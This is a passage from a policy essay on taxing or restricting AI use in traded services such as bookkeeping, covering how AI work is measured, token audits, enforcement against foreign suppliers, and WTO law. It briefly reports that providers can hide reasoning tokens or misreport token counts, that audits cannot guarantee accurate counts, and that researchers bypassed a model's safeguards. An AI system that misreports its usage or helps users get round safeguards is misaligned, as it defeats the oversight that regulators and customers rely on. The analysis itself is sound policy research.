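| Human hours | Employment | Pad the timesheets | None on the count, but the benchmark goes out of date |
| Whether a person took the decision | A right to human judgment | Sign without reading | None |

Tokens are a poor guide to how much work AI has done, though they seem a natural choice because providers already count them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 500 software problems, four times each. The most expensive of a model's four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. GPT-5 averaged over 1.5 million fewer tokens than Kimi K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same problems. The extra tokens often achieved nothing, as models in the most expensive runs repeatedly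 reopened and re-edited the same files.

Token counts also don't track the human effort that AI replaces. Experts had estimated how long each of those problems would take a developer. Of the problems they put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they put at over an hour. Bookkeeping is more repetitive than fixing software, so its token use probably varies less, but the differences between models would remain.

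Token spending also depends on how the instructions are written. According to *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cutting a full task specification down to a plain prose description raised token spending by 29.7%. A bookkeeping office could therefore lower its tax by writing better instructions, without having AI do any less of the work.

Irwin and colleagues expect the number of tokens needed for a given piece of work to stay constant as models improve. That holds for the finished answer, but an agent also uses tokens to read files, plan and correct itself, and a better model may need fewer tokens for these steps. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks such as making posters and presentations, GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than the older GPT-5.2.

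Raw token counts are also hard to compare between companies, because their models split text differently. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), GPT-4o used about five times as many tokens per run as Claude but cost only 2.25 times as much. Some tokens also take far less computation to process than others. According to *Agentic-imodels* (2026), when an agent rereads an earlier part of its own conversation, providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for the stored tokens. Two offices could therefore each report 2 billion tokens even though one had used several times as much computation as the other.

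Spending is a better measure in this respect, because the bill already reflects the discount. It is also easy to check against invoices when an office rents its model from an independent company. It works less well when the office buys from a related company at an artificial price, or pays a flat fee for accounting software that includes AI.

Computation is the right measure for a restraint meant to limit strain on the electricity grid, but a bad one for almost any other purpose, because one model may draft the same set of accounts with half the computation another needs.

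The measures based on people come closer to what most AI restraints protect, but they depend on records that the supplier writes. If AI does nine of the ten tasks in a bookkeeping contract, the office can reduce AI's share from 90% to 47% by listing its one human task as ten steps. Human hours are harder to invent, because an inspector can compare timesheets with payroll. But if a contract that once took 1,500 hours now takes 300, the hours don't show whether AI or ordinary accounting software saved the other 1,200.

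Compliance with a duty to check accounts depends on whether a qualified person reviewed them. More efficient AI models don't change that, but the usual evidence of review is a signature, which a person can give without reading the accounts. A client could detect this by planting errors in some of the documents it sends and seeing whether the office catches them. The test would not detect an office that has a second AI model do the reading.

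If the home restraint is a tax, the import charge has to use the same base, so the home law already sets the measure. The remaining problem is finding the true figure.

### Auditing the count

In the €100,000 bookkeeping contract, the office uses 2 billion tokens and the client owes €1,000 under a 10% charge. If the office falsely declares 400 million tokens, the charge falls to €200 and the home authority loses €800.

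The most detailed proposal for catching false counts is the three-stage audit in the paper by Irwin and colleagues. The cloud company would carry it out, moving to a more intrusive stage only if the previous one failed:

1. In a black-box audit, the cloud company compares the AI developer's reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that doesn't settle the count, the developer pays a standard rate, based on the average number of tokens that a run of that type of model uses, with separate rates for different languages.
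3. As a last resort, the developer must show outside auditors how its model generated the output, so that they can confirm the count themselves.

Irwin and colleagues admit that the black-box audit and the standard rates are both "unsolved problems", so for now an audit would have to start with the inspection they meant as a last resort. Developers will resist inspection because it exposes trade secrets.

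The black-box audit is hard because a developer knows far more than its auditor. The developer can represent the same text with fewer tokens, or report a cheaper model than the one it ran. It can also leave out reasoning, the text that many models generate before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that most major providers charge customers for this text but show them only a summary. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a firm that is both the cloud company and the developer, such as Google, so that firm would be auditing itself.

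Standard rates remove the need to count how much AI was used, but the authority must still know which model the developer ran. The variation that Bai and colleagues found between runs matters less here, because high and low usage largely cancel out over the thousands of runs in a year's bookkeeping. Differences between offices persist, so an office that writes careful instructions will use less than the average all year and overpay under a standard rate.

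Researchers disagree about how well audits work even with better access. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an auditor with access to the model needs about 70 queries to reliably catch a provider that misreports. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that method and two others and concluded that such audits can't guarantee accurate counts while the provider controls the evidence. Both papers study providers that overcharge customers by reporting too many tokens, whereas a tax authority worries about providers that report too few.

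When an office abroad prepares accounts for a home client, the office is more likely than the AI developer to misreport how much AI it used. The developer owes the home government nothing on its sale to the office, so it has no reason to hide the office's use, and it wants to be paid for every token. Its records are therefore useful, and they already exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing AI while it runs and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter the tokens in every request as part of normal billing. A home client could require its bookkeeper to have the provider send the totals directly to the client.

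Even a genuine total doesn't show which client the work was for. Suppose the office has five similar clients, one of them in the home country, and uses 10 billion tokens for all five. It can assign 400 million to the home client and 2.4 billion to each of the others, and the sum will still match the provider's invoice. A separate account for each client would make this misreporting harder, but an employee can still do one client's work while logged into another's account. To detect that, an auditor would have to compare the work in each account with the client's own documents, which would require access to the files of clients who have nothing to do with the home country.

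### Models on the office's own machines

An office that runs a downloaded model on its own computers escapes the audit entirely, and its equipment can be easy to overlook. Two billion tokens a year averages about 63 a second, which a single server can handle.

Governments could look for the computers that run AI instead of counting tokens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cloud companies' records as ready for use, but those records leave out computers on a customer's own premises. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre, but they can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, and they wouldn't reveal a single server in a bookkeeping office.

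A meter inside the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, already counts the operations it performs, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. One design for a tamper-resistant meter would take up less than 1% of the chip, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the meters would take another four years to become common. They could hardly be widespread before mid-2032, and chips already in use would still have no meter.

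Another approach is hardware attestation, in which a sealed-off part of a processor signs a statement of what code it ran. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari estimates that this is two to three years away for AI services. The hardware exists, and Google rents out computers with it, but none of the four providers offers signed statements through its ordinary AI service. Ansari puts cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output roughly five to ten years away, because generating a proof for a large model still takes far too much computation. These timings are one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed with five, and was more pessimistic about the other two.

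Attestation also can't establish the total amount of AI used to produce an import, which a tax would need to measure. A signed statement can show that a machine processed 400 million tokens for a client, but it can't rule out that the office processed another 1.6 billion on a machine it didn't disclose. Ruling that out would require help from the office's own government. If that government preferred to help its exporters, verification would be even harder, because Ansari found none of the twenty methods adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

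### Looking for AI in the finished work

These records matter because the accounts themselves don't reveal how much AI went into them. Early attempts to detect AI-written text went badly. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it six months later. Later detectors do much better on long passages of unedited prose but are less reliable on short texts and on text that a person or another program has reworded.

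Small error rates matter when a tax or an import ban depends on the result. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work would flag 1,000 of every 100,000 suppliers who didn't use AI, and those suppliers would struggle to prove that they hadn't.

Bookkeeping is an especially bad case because most of the product is figures. The tax due on an invoice has one correct value, whether a model or a person worked it out. Irwin and colleagues recommend research into whether watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a developer can build into a model's output, could identify the model and confirm the token count. A model can leave such a pattern in a long report by using some words more often than others, but it can't vary the figures in a column of sums without making them wrong. And someone who runs a downloaded model can usually switch the watermark off.

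Detectors could still help inspectors decide whom to audit, particularly in translation, illustration or marketing, where the product is mostly words or images. They can't show whether someone has met a duty to check accounts, because AI-drafted accounts remain AI-drafted even after a person has checked them properly.

### What a default value corrects

When an authority can't trust the declared figure, it can charge on a default value, as CBAM does for steel. The home country can reasonably base that default on the tokens its own bookkeepers report when they pay the domestic tax. If they average 2 billion on a contract of this size, the authority can ignore the office's unverified claim of 400 million and charge the client €1,000, which is the correct amount in this example.

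It won't be right for everyone. Suppose four foreign offices have contracts like this one, and a verified token count costs €600. Each client will verify or accept the default, whichever costs less.

| Tokens the office really uses | Tax on true use | What the client pays with a €1,000 default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | €250 | €850, including €600 for verification |
| 1 billion | €500 | €1,000 |
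| 2 billion | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 4.5 billion | €2,250 | €1,000 |

The default overcharges the offices that use little AI and undercharges the one that uses the most. The authority could respond by raising the default to the average of the offices that haven't verified, which is 2.5 billion tokens, or €1,250. The office with 1 billion then has reason to verify, which raises the average of the rest to 3.25 billion. The office with 2 billion then verifies as well. Only the heaviest user is left, and the default charges it the full €2,250. Every office now pays tax on its actual use, but verification cost the other three €1,800, more than the €1,750 they owe in tax.

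Verification is affordable for steel because one visit to a mill covers thousands of tonnes, but it can cost more than a low tax on a small part of a service's price. For a contract a tenth of the size, the default charge would be €100 and verification might still cost €600, so nobody would verify. The charge would become a flat tax on imported bookkeeping, and an office whose staff did everything by hand would pay as much as one that automated everything. A default based on home firms would probably hurt offices in low-wage countries most, since they have more reason to employ people instead of automating.

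A cheaper check might be enough. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, one trial run costing eleven cents predicted the spending on a new task under other instructions and settings to within about 36%, compared with a typical error of 161% without a trial. Those were coding tasks, but an authority could similarly have an office process one sample month of accounts. An estimate with a 36% error is too imprecise for calculating a tax bill, but it would easily expose an office that declares only a fifth of its true use, provided the office runs the sample with the same model it uses for its clients.

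### Sending the low-AI work to the regulated market

A declaration of 400 million tokens could also be true, because an office can reshuffle its work much as steel exporters can. The office with five clients might assign its most experienced bookkeepers to the home client and use AI for more of the other four clients' work. It would then use 400 million tokens for the home client and 2.4 billion for each of the others. The charge would fall from €1,000 to €200, but the office would still use 10 billion tokens in all.

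The numbers are the same as in the false declaration, but the contract is in order, so no audit of it will find a problem. A government that wants more human attention to its own companies' accounts has achieved its aim, but one that wants less AI delegation worldwide has lost €800 in revenue without any reduction in delegation.

The authority could base the charge on the office's average across all its clients, which is 2 billion tokens however the office arranges its staff. The authority would then need the office's worldwide records, and the office could avoid this average by splitting into two companies, one for the regulated market and one for everyone else. Using an average for the whole exporting country would remove the benefit of splitting, but no single office could then lower its clients' charge by using less AI.

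Reshuffling is easiest when the regulated market is small. If four of the office's five clients were in countries with the charge, the office could keep its total at 10 billion tokens and give those four 400 million each only by using the other 8.4 billion on the fifth client, whose books don't contain that much work. A group of countries with the same charge would therefore lose less to reshuffling than any of them would alone.

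### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with invisible inputs

Governments have faced this problem before. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. As amended, it bans imports of these substances from non-members and provides for a ban on listed products that contain them, such as refrigerators. It also raises the possibility of restricting products "produced with, but not containing" the substances. An example is a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent, which evaporates and leaves the board looking like any other.

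The treaty gave its members until 1 January 1994 to decide whether restrictions on goods of this last kind were feasible. In *Decision IV/27*, they asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) to study this. UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993) summarizes the findings that Stephen Andersen, a co-chair of the panel, presented in Geneva that year. He said that many products contained no trace of the substances, and that traces in others were very hard to detect. Testing would raise technical, administrative and regulatory problems. The phase-out might be over before a detection system was working, and almost every country with the potential to export had already joined the treaty. The panel judged a ban "not practicable". In November 1993, the members agreed in *Decision V/17* that it was not feasible "at this stage", and asked the panel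 to keep the question under review.

The technical reasons apply to AI almost unchanged, but the other reasons don't. The members could safely give up on invisible inputs because the substances were disappearing and hardly any exporters remained outside the treaty. AI use is growing, and a country that restrained it alone would have nearly all of its trading partners outside its rules. The precedent therefore suggests that testing goods at the border would be difficult, and it gives little reassurance about the consequences of not testing them.

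Four years later, the panel was more hopeful about methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to fumigate soil and stored crops. TEAP (1997) again found tests of the product unreliable. Crops from treated soil may contain extra bromide, but so may crops from volcanic soil, and a grower can wash the bromide out of treated soil before planting. Yet the panel considered trade controls feasible if they relied on records and inspections: a certificate from the shipper or an authority stating that nobody had used methyl bromide, quarantine records of other treatments, field inspections by national officials, and controlled records of the chemical's sale.

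That was a judgment about what could work, and the treaty never put it into practice. Article 4 now bans imports of methyl bromide from non-members but has no clause on goods grown with it. Sales records would also have been easier to keep for methyl bromide than for AI. A farmer had to buy more of it for each fumigation, so each purchase could be recorded. A bookkeeping office that rents its AI model leaves similar billing records, but an office that downloads one can use it for years without buying anything again.

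## Enforcing the rule on services delivered remotely

Accounts prepared abroad arrive by email, so customs officers cannot hold them until someone proves that a person checked them. A government has to enforce the rule through someone involved in the sale: the supplier, its local representative, the buyer, an app store or cloud host, a payment company or an internet provider. Governments have tried each of these against foreign websites, apps or AI services, and have done best when someone inside the country had something to lose.

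### The supplier and its representative

The obvious procedure is to notify the supplier, fine it and collect the money. European regulators tried this with Clearview AI, an American company that has copied billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. They found that the company had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* lists fines of €20 million each from Italy, Greece and France in 2022, and another €5.2 million from France in 2023 for ignoring the French regulator's order. Fortune (2024) reported that the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024.

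By April 2025 Clearview had paid none of this, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. Greece sent notice of its decision through its foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, but nobody from the company collected it. Italy's regulator also had trouble notifying the company and turned to the US Federal Trade Commission for help (Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*).

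Delivering the notice wouldn't have been enough to collect the fine, because Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU that a regulator could seize, and no treaty obliges American authorities to collect a European regulator's fine. The Austrian digital rights group noyb has since filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. If it succeeds, the managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

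The UK is the only country where Clearview has fought a fine in court. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in 2022, and a tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025 but later let the company appeal (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)). The next hearing is scheduled for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026)). A final victory for the regulator would establish that British law applies to Clearview, but the regulator would still have to collect the fine.

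Clearview is an extreme case because it says it has no customers in the EU, so it loses little revenue from a European ban on its product. A bookkeeping office that earns €100,000 a year from one European client has a stronger reason to obey, because it could lose the contract even if it ignored a fine.

Even companies with offices in Europe can be slow to pay fines. Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), because a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. But Google and Meta have Irish subsidiaries and bank accounts, so the regulator can still collect the money once a court confirms the fines.

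Governments try to reach suppliers based abroad by requiring them to appoint a local representative. The GDPR imposes this duty, and so does the AI Act for foreign providers of high-risk systems. Clearview never appointed a representative. Even when a supplier complies, the representative may be little more than a mailing address. In 2021 the High Court in London threw out a claim against the British representative of an American data company because the representative wasn't liable for the company's actions.

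A bookkeeping law could avoid this by making the representative jointly liable and requiring a deposit, as some EU countries already do when a foreign company registers for VAT. But small offices would struggle to find a representative, because nobody will accept liability for an unknown office without inspecting it or charging a high fee.

### The buyer, and how governments collect VAT

Regulators can reach Clearview's users more easily than the company itself. In February 2021, a year before Italy fined Clearview, the Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, fined the national police SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000) because officers had used the software unlawfully. According to IMY's *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*, the regulator also ordered the police to train their staff and to have the data they had sent to Clearview erased as far as possible. The Dutch regulator banned the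 use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies that they risked large fines for working with it.

VAT authorities have relied on buyers for much longer. When a business in the EU buys a service from abroad, the supplier normally charges no VAT. Instead, the buyer calculates the tax and enters it on its own return, a procedure called the reverse charge. At a VAT rate of 20%, the client in the €100,000 bookkeeping contract declares €20,000 as tax due. If everything the client sells is subject to VAT, it deducts the same amount on that return and pays nothing.

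The reverse charge works well partly because most clients gain nothing by cheating. A charge on the tokens used to prepare the accounts would have to be non-deductible to have any effect, so a client could keep €1,000 by leaving it off the return. The tax office would have to look for omissions, but it could start with the €100,000 invoice, which names a foreign supplier and which the client needs to reduce its taxable profit.

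Most of the services banks sell are exempt from VAT, so banks generally can't deduct much of the VAT on what they buy, and the reverse charge costs them money. They pay it anyway because auditors examine their books and a bank that conceals purchases risks its licence.

Consumers don't file VAT returns, so the EU asks the foreign seller to register. The One Stop Shop lets a company outside the EU register in one member state for the services it sells to consumers in all 27. The company charges the VAT rate of each customer's country, files one quarterly return and makes one payment, which the member state divides among the others. The seller generally needs two matching pieces of evidence to establish where a customer is, such as a billing address and the location of the internet connection.

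The first version of the EU's VAT scheme, which covered only digital services such as apps and streaming, collected about €3 billion in 2015 and €4.5 billion in 2018, according to the European Commission. The EU extended the scheme to goods in 2021, and the combined schemes brought in more than €33 billion in 2024. The earlier figures are a better guide to AI services, because much of the recent money is VAT on parcels. Both sets of figures include VAT on sales by EU companies to customers in other member states.

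A foreign seller can still avoid registering, and a small one will probably go unpunished. A consumer can also claim to be a business, or to live elsewhere. Large sellers usually register, because they have other interests in Europe and can pass the tax on to customers.

VAT is a good model for collecting a charge because the authority needs only the price and the customer's location, which both appear in ordinary business records. It is a poor model for checking how a supplier works. For example, registering a foreign bookkeeping office wouldn't show whether anyone there had checked the accounts.

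### App stores and hosts

A few companies distribute most of the world's apps, so a government can put legal duties on those companies instead of on thousands of developers. EU VAT law already does this by normally treating an app store as the seller of the apps in it.

The EU may soon find out how well the method works for AI. Its ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Apple and Meta already face questions from the Commission about the availability of such apps on their services.

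The United States had tested a much stronger version on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A 2024 law threatened app stores and hosting companies with penalties of up to $5,000 for each user they helped to reach the app. Apple and Google complied by removing it in January 2025, then restored it the following month after the government assured them that it wouldn't penalise them. But people who had already installed the app kept using it for most of that time, and TikTok offered Android users a direct download from its website.

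App stores are useful for enforcing rules on directly imported AI, such as a bookkeeping assistant that runs on a phone. A foreign office that emails finished accounts to its clients doesn't need an app store. The nearest equivalent would be an online freelance marketplace, but a client and a bookkeeper who meet there can arrange their next contract privately.

### Payments

Unless an app is free, a government can act against its remote supplier through the payments the supplier receives. The United States did this with foreign gambling websites that took bets from Americans but had no offices in the country. Antigua, where some of the sites were based, challenged American restrictions at the WTO. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets. Since June 2010, a regulation under the act has required payment companies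 to have procedures for identifying and blocking such payments.

Card payments are the easiest to block. Every merchant that accepts cards has a category code, and one code covers betting. The bank that issued the card can automatically decline any transaction that carries that code when the customer isn't present.

PartyGaming, a large gambling company listed in London, stopped taking American bets as soon as the act became law. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and took over much of the business. In 2011 American prosecutors accused them of disguising gambling payments as purchases of jewellery and golf balls from fake online shops. In 2012 PokerStars settled for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing. It had operated in the country for five years despite payment blocking, but it needed American bank accounts, which prosecutors could seize. Offshore sites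 have since turned to cryptocurrency, which avoids the card networks.

Bookkeeping would be harder to block than gambling, because the authorities want to stop only some of the trade. An accounting firm has the same merchant category code whether or not anyone checks the accounts. Companies also tend to pay their bookkeepers by bank transfer, which doesn't include a merchant code. The banks would need a list of suppliers to refuse, and the American agencies declined to make one for gambling because it was too hard to decide which sites were unlawful. A country that licensed bookkeeping offices could give banks a list of the licensed ones, but the banks would still have to recognise which other payments were for bookkeeping.

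### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The last option is to block the connection. Internet providers in Italy already do this for unlicensed gambling sites, using a list of addresses that the authorities send them. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, citing a lack of legal basis for collecting personal data, OpenAI itself blocked visitors whose connections appeared to be Italian. It restored access in late April after responding to the regulator's concerns.

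A user can get round either kind of block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through another country. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) examines Italy's ban using data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. If output changed only in Italy, the ban was the likely cause.

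The ban had no significant effect on how much the Italians produced overall. About 23% of users did some recorded work on an average day, and the estimated increase of 0.6 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance. But Italians closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and other tasks for programmers. The daily chance that a user closed one fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

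The effects differed by experience. Users with newer accounts became about 8% more likely to do some work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been distracting beginners or wasting their time with its mistakes. The study covers ChatGPT in early 2023, so it doesn't show what a ban would do to programmers who rely on today's much stronger models.

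*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, reported a far larger effect that some people still quote, a fall in output of around 50%. That figure covers only releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish, and 2.4% of users published one on a given day. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and it lasted two working days. The other measures of output showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper, which covers over four times as many users, replaces this version.

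Both versions report signs that Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, rose by roughly a tenth, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. The searches don't show how many people used a VPN, and the researchers had no daily figures for that. Programmers' steady output doesn't prove that most of them evaded the ban, because they could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant it didn't cover.

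Kreitmeir and Raschky add that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices. A block is therefore likely to affect someone at an office computer more than the same person at home, which suits an AI restraint aimed at businesses. But the block only keeps domestic bookkeepers from using a foreign AI service, and does not affect accounts that a foreign office prepared with the same service.

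### An order that a supplier could not apply

A government has much more power over a supplier in its own country than over one abroad. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call it the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

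Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

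On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, whereas Clearview had ignored European regulators for years. But the order depended on a fact the company didn't record about its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, warned that business customers could have the same problem if they built a controlled model into their own tools and some of their staff were foreign nationals.

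Anyone drafting an AI restraint should therefore ask what the supplier can find out. A rule that applies to clients in a particular country is practical, because sellers already establish a customer's location for VAT. A rule that lets a model draft accounts only if a person will check them is much harder for the model's developer to apply, because the developer can't see what happens after the draft leaves its servers. If the developer had that duty and faced a large penalty, it might refuse all bookkeeping work in the country, so the duty should fall on the bookkeeper or the client instead.

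Even a supplier that tries to exclude a country will miss some users. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American AI companies officially don't serve China, but Chinese researchers and company experts use their models through proxies abroad, and the authorities have tolerated it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes reports that someone in China gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions.

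### Models that anyone can download

All these methods work by cutting off a continuing relationship, which an open-weight model doesn't require. Once an office has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, it can run the model on its own computer. The office then has no account that a developer could close, makes no payments that a bank could block, and sends no requests abroad that a network block could stop.

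In January 2025, Italy tried to enforce its data protection rules against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had just become famous. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, the company told the regulator that it didn't operate in Italy, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Anyone in Italy could still download R1 and run it without sending DeepSeek any data.

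The United States had a larger argument about this in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry tests at a much lower price than comparable American models, and on 27 July it published the model's weights. American officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the officials floated a ban on government use, emergency powers over commercial transactions, disclosure rules and export controls on what American companies obtain from abroad.

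A ban would have affected many American businesses. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, and that the delivery company DoorDash and the legal software firm Harvey also use Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most companies do, so Chinese models' share of national use may be much lower.

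A group of 179 AI companies wrote to the government to oppose restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic didn't sign. It opposes a general ban on open weights but wants to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' output, and it supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Many of these companies use free Chinese models or compete with them, so their positions are not surprising.

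Just Security proposes to let any model into the American market once it passes tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. MacCarthy would enforce such a condition on downloads by requiring cloud companies and the websites GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish models, to confirm that a foreign model has passed before they host it.

The government could hold cloud companies responsible, which would probably work best for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few businesses own that much hardware, so most American users would have to rent it from a cloud company.

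Removing models from American websites would work badly for small models, the kind a bookkeeping office is likely to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that free programs run compressed versions on ordinary computers. People could still get a removed model from a foreign site or from someone who already had a copy. They could also modify it slightly and publish it under another name, and a host would struggle to recognise every variant.

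Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push AI use into places where nobody can audit it. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. The survey shows that a prohibition alone doesn't ensure compliance, but not that it increases total use or that those employees would have used an approved tool. Still, a government that wants records of AI use has a reason to let businesses use a legal service that keeps them.

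Controlling downloads at home would not affect imported accounts, because the foreign office that prepares them downloads its model in its own country, from any site it chooses. The home government can only set terms for the client who buys the accounts.

### Which buyers a government can reach

Public bodies are the easiest buyers to control because the government can write the duty into their contracts. The US Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from their systems without having to decide what private companies may use.

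EU banks must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and contracts for important functions must give supervisors a right to inspect. If a bank bought credit scores from a firm in Morocco, the bank's supervisor could ask for evidence that a person had overseen the system, and act against the bank if there was none. Other large companies have no such supervisor, but they have outside auditors, and managers who don't want to sign a false declaration. The companies' own staff are harder to control, as the cybersecurity survey suggests.

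Governments mostly can't enforce the rule against individuals. Someone who asks a foreign chatbot to prepare a household budget files no return and keeps no records, and inspecting people's computers would be out of proportion to the harm. Governments can still collect a tax if the user pays a large registered provider, but they can't enforce a duty to have a person check the result.

In the earlier case of 50 units, suppose that public bodies, banks and large companies buy 8 of the 12 units of unchecked work that return as imports, and that they all now insist on a check. That leaves the other 4 imported units and the 8 that serve third markets, so leakage falls from 40% to 24%. A perfect import measure would reduce it to 16%.

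Small companies are too numerous to inspect and often have no auditor, so the government could exempt small buyers openly, as CBAM exempts small importers, instead of keeping a duty it can't enforce. This would be a serious concession for bookkeeping, because small companies buy so much of it.

But the rule is easier to enforce for accounts than for most services, because companies have to send figures from their accounts to the authorities. The tax office could require every company to name the person who checked its accounts. It would need to refuse filings without a name, since a lighter penalty might not be enough. If it only stopped companies from deducting the cost of unchecked accounts, a company that pays 25% tax on its profits would still choose them. They would cost it the full €30, while checked accounts at €60 would cost €45 after the deduction. A company could still name someone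 who had never opened the file, but that person would have to be willing to risk their professional qualification.

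## Testing a measure on goods against WTO law

A factory in Vietnam makes a steel bracket that holds the hoist on a small crane. An AI system designed the bracket, and no engineer reviewed the design. The importing country could impose a charge, by placing a 10% tax on the tokens its own manufacturers use for design and an equal charge on imports. Or it could impose a condition, by requiring a qualified engineer to review every AI design and refusing foreign brackets without such a review. Vietnam could challenge either measure at the WTO, where a panel would judge it under GATT.

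The panel would start by classifying the measure as a border duty, an internal tax or a regulation. It would then ask whether AI-designed and human-designed brackets are "like" products, and whether the measure treats imports worse than domestic products or one country's products worse than another's. A measure that fails these tests can still be lawful if one of GATT's exceptions covers it.

### Duty, tax or regulation

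GATT Article II forbids each member from charging import duties above the maximums it has promised. If a country's maximum for brackets is 2% and it already charges that, it collects €1 on a €50 bracket. Adding even 20 cents would break the promise. Internal taxes have no maximum, but Article III forbids a government from taxing imports more heavily than like domestic products. A government with a token tax would therefore prefer its import charge to count as an internal tax.

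A charge's label doesn't settle whether it is a border duty or an internal tax. Magnaghi explains in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* (2026) that panels look at the event that makes the charge due. The charge is a border duty if the importer owes it because the product entered the country, and an internal tax if the importer owes it because someone sold or used the product there. In *China – Auto Parts* (2008), a Chinese charge on imported car parts counted as internal because it depended on how factories in China later used them. Lawyers still disagree about which kind of charge CBAM is.

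Article II:2(a) of *The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* lets a government collect, on importation, a charge equivalent to an internal tax on the like domestic product or on "an article from which the imported product has been manufactured". Steel is plainly such an article for a steel bracket. Tokens are harder to fit into this category because the bracket isn't made from them.

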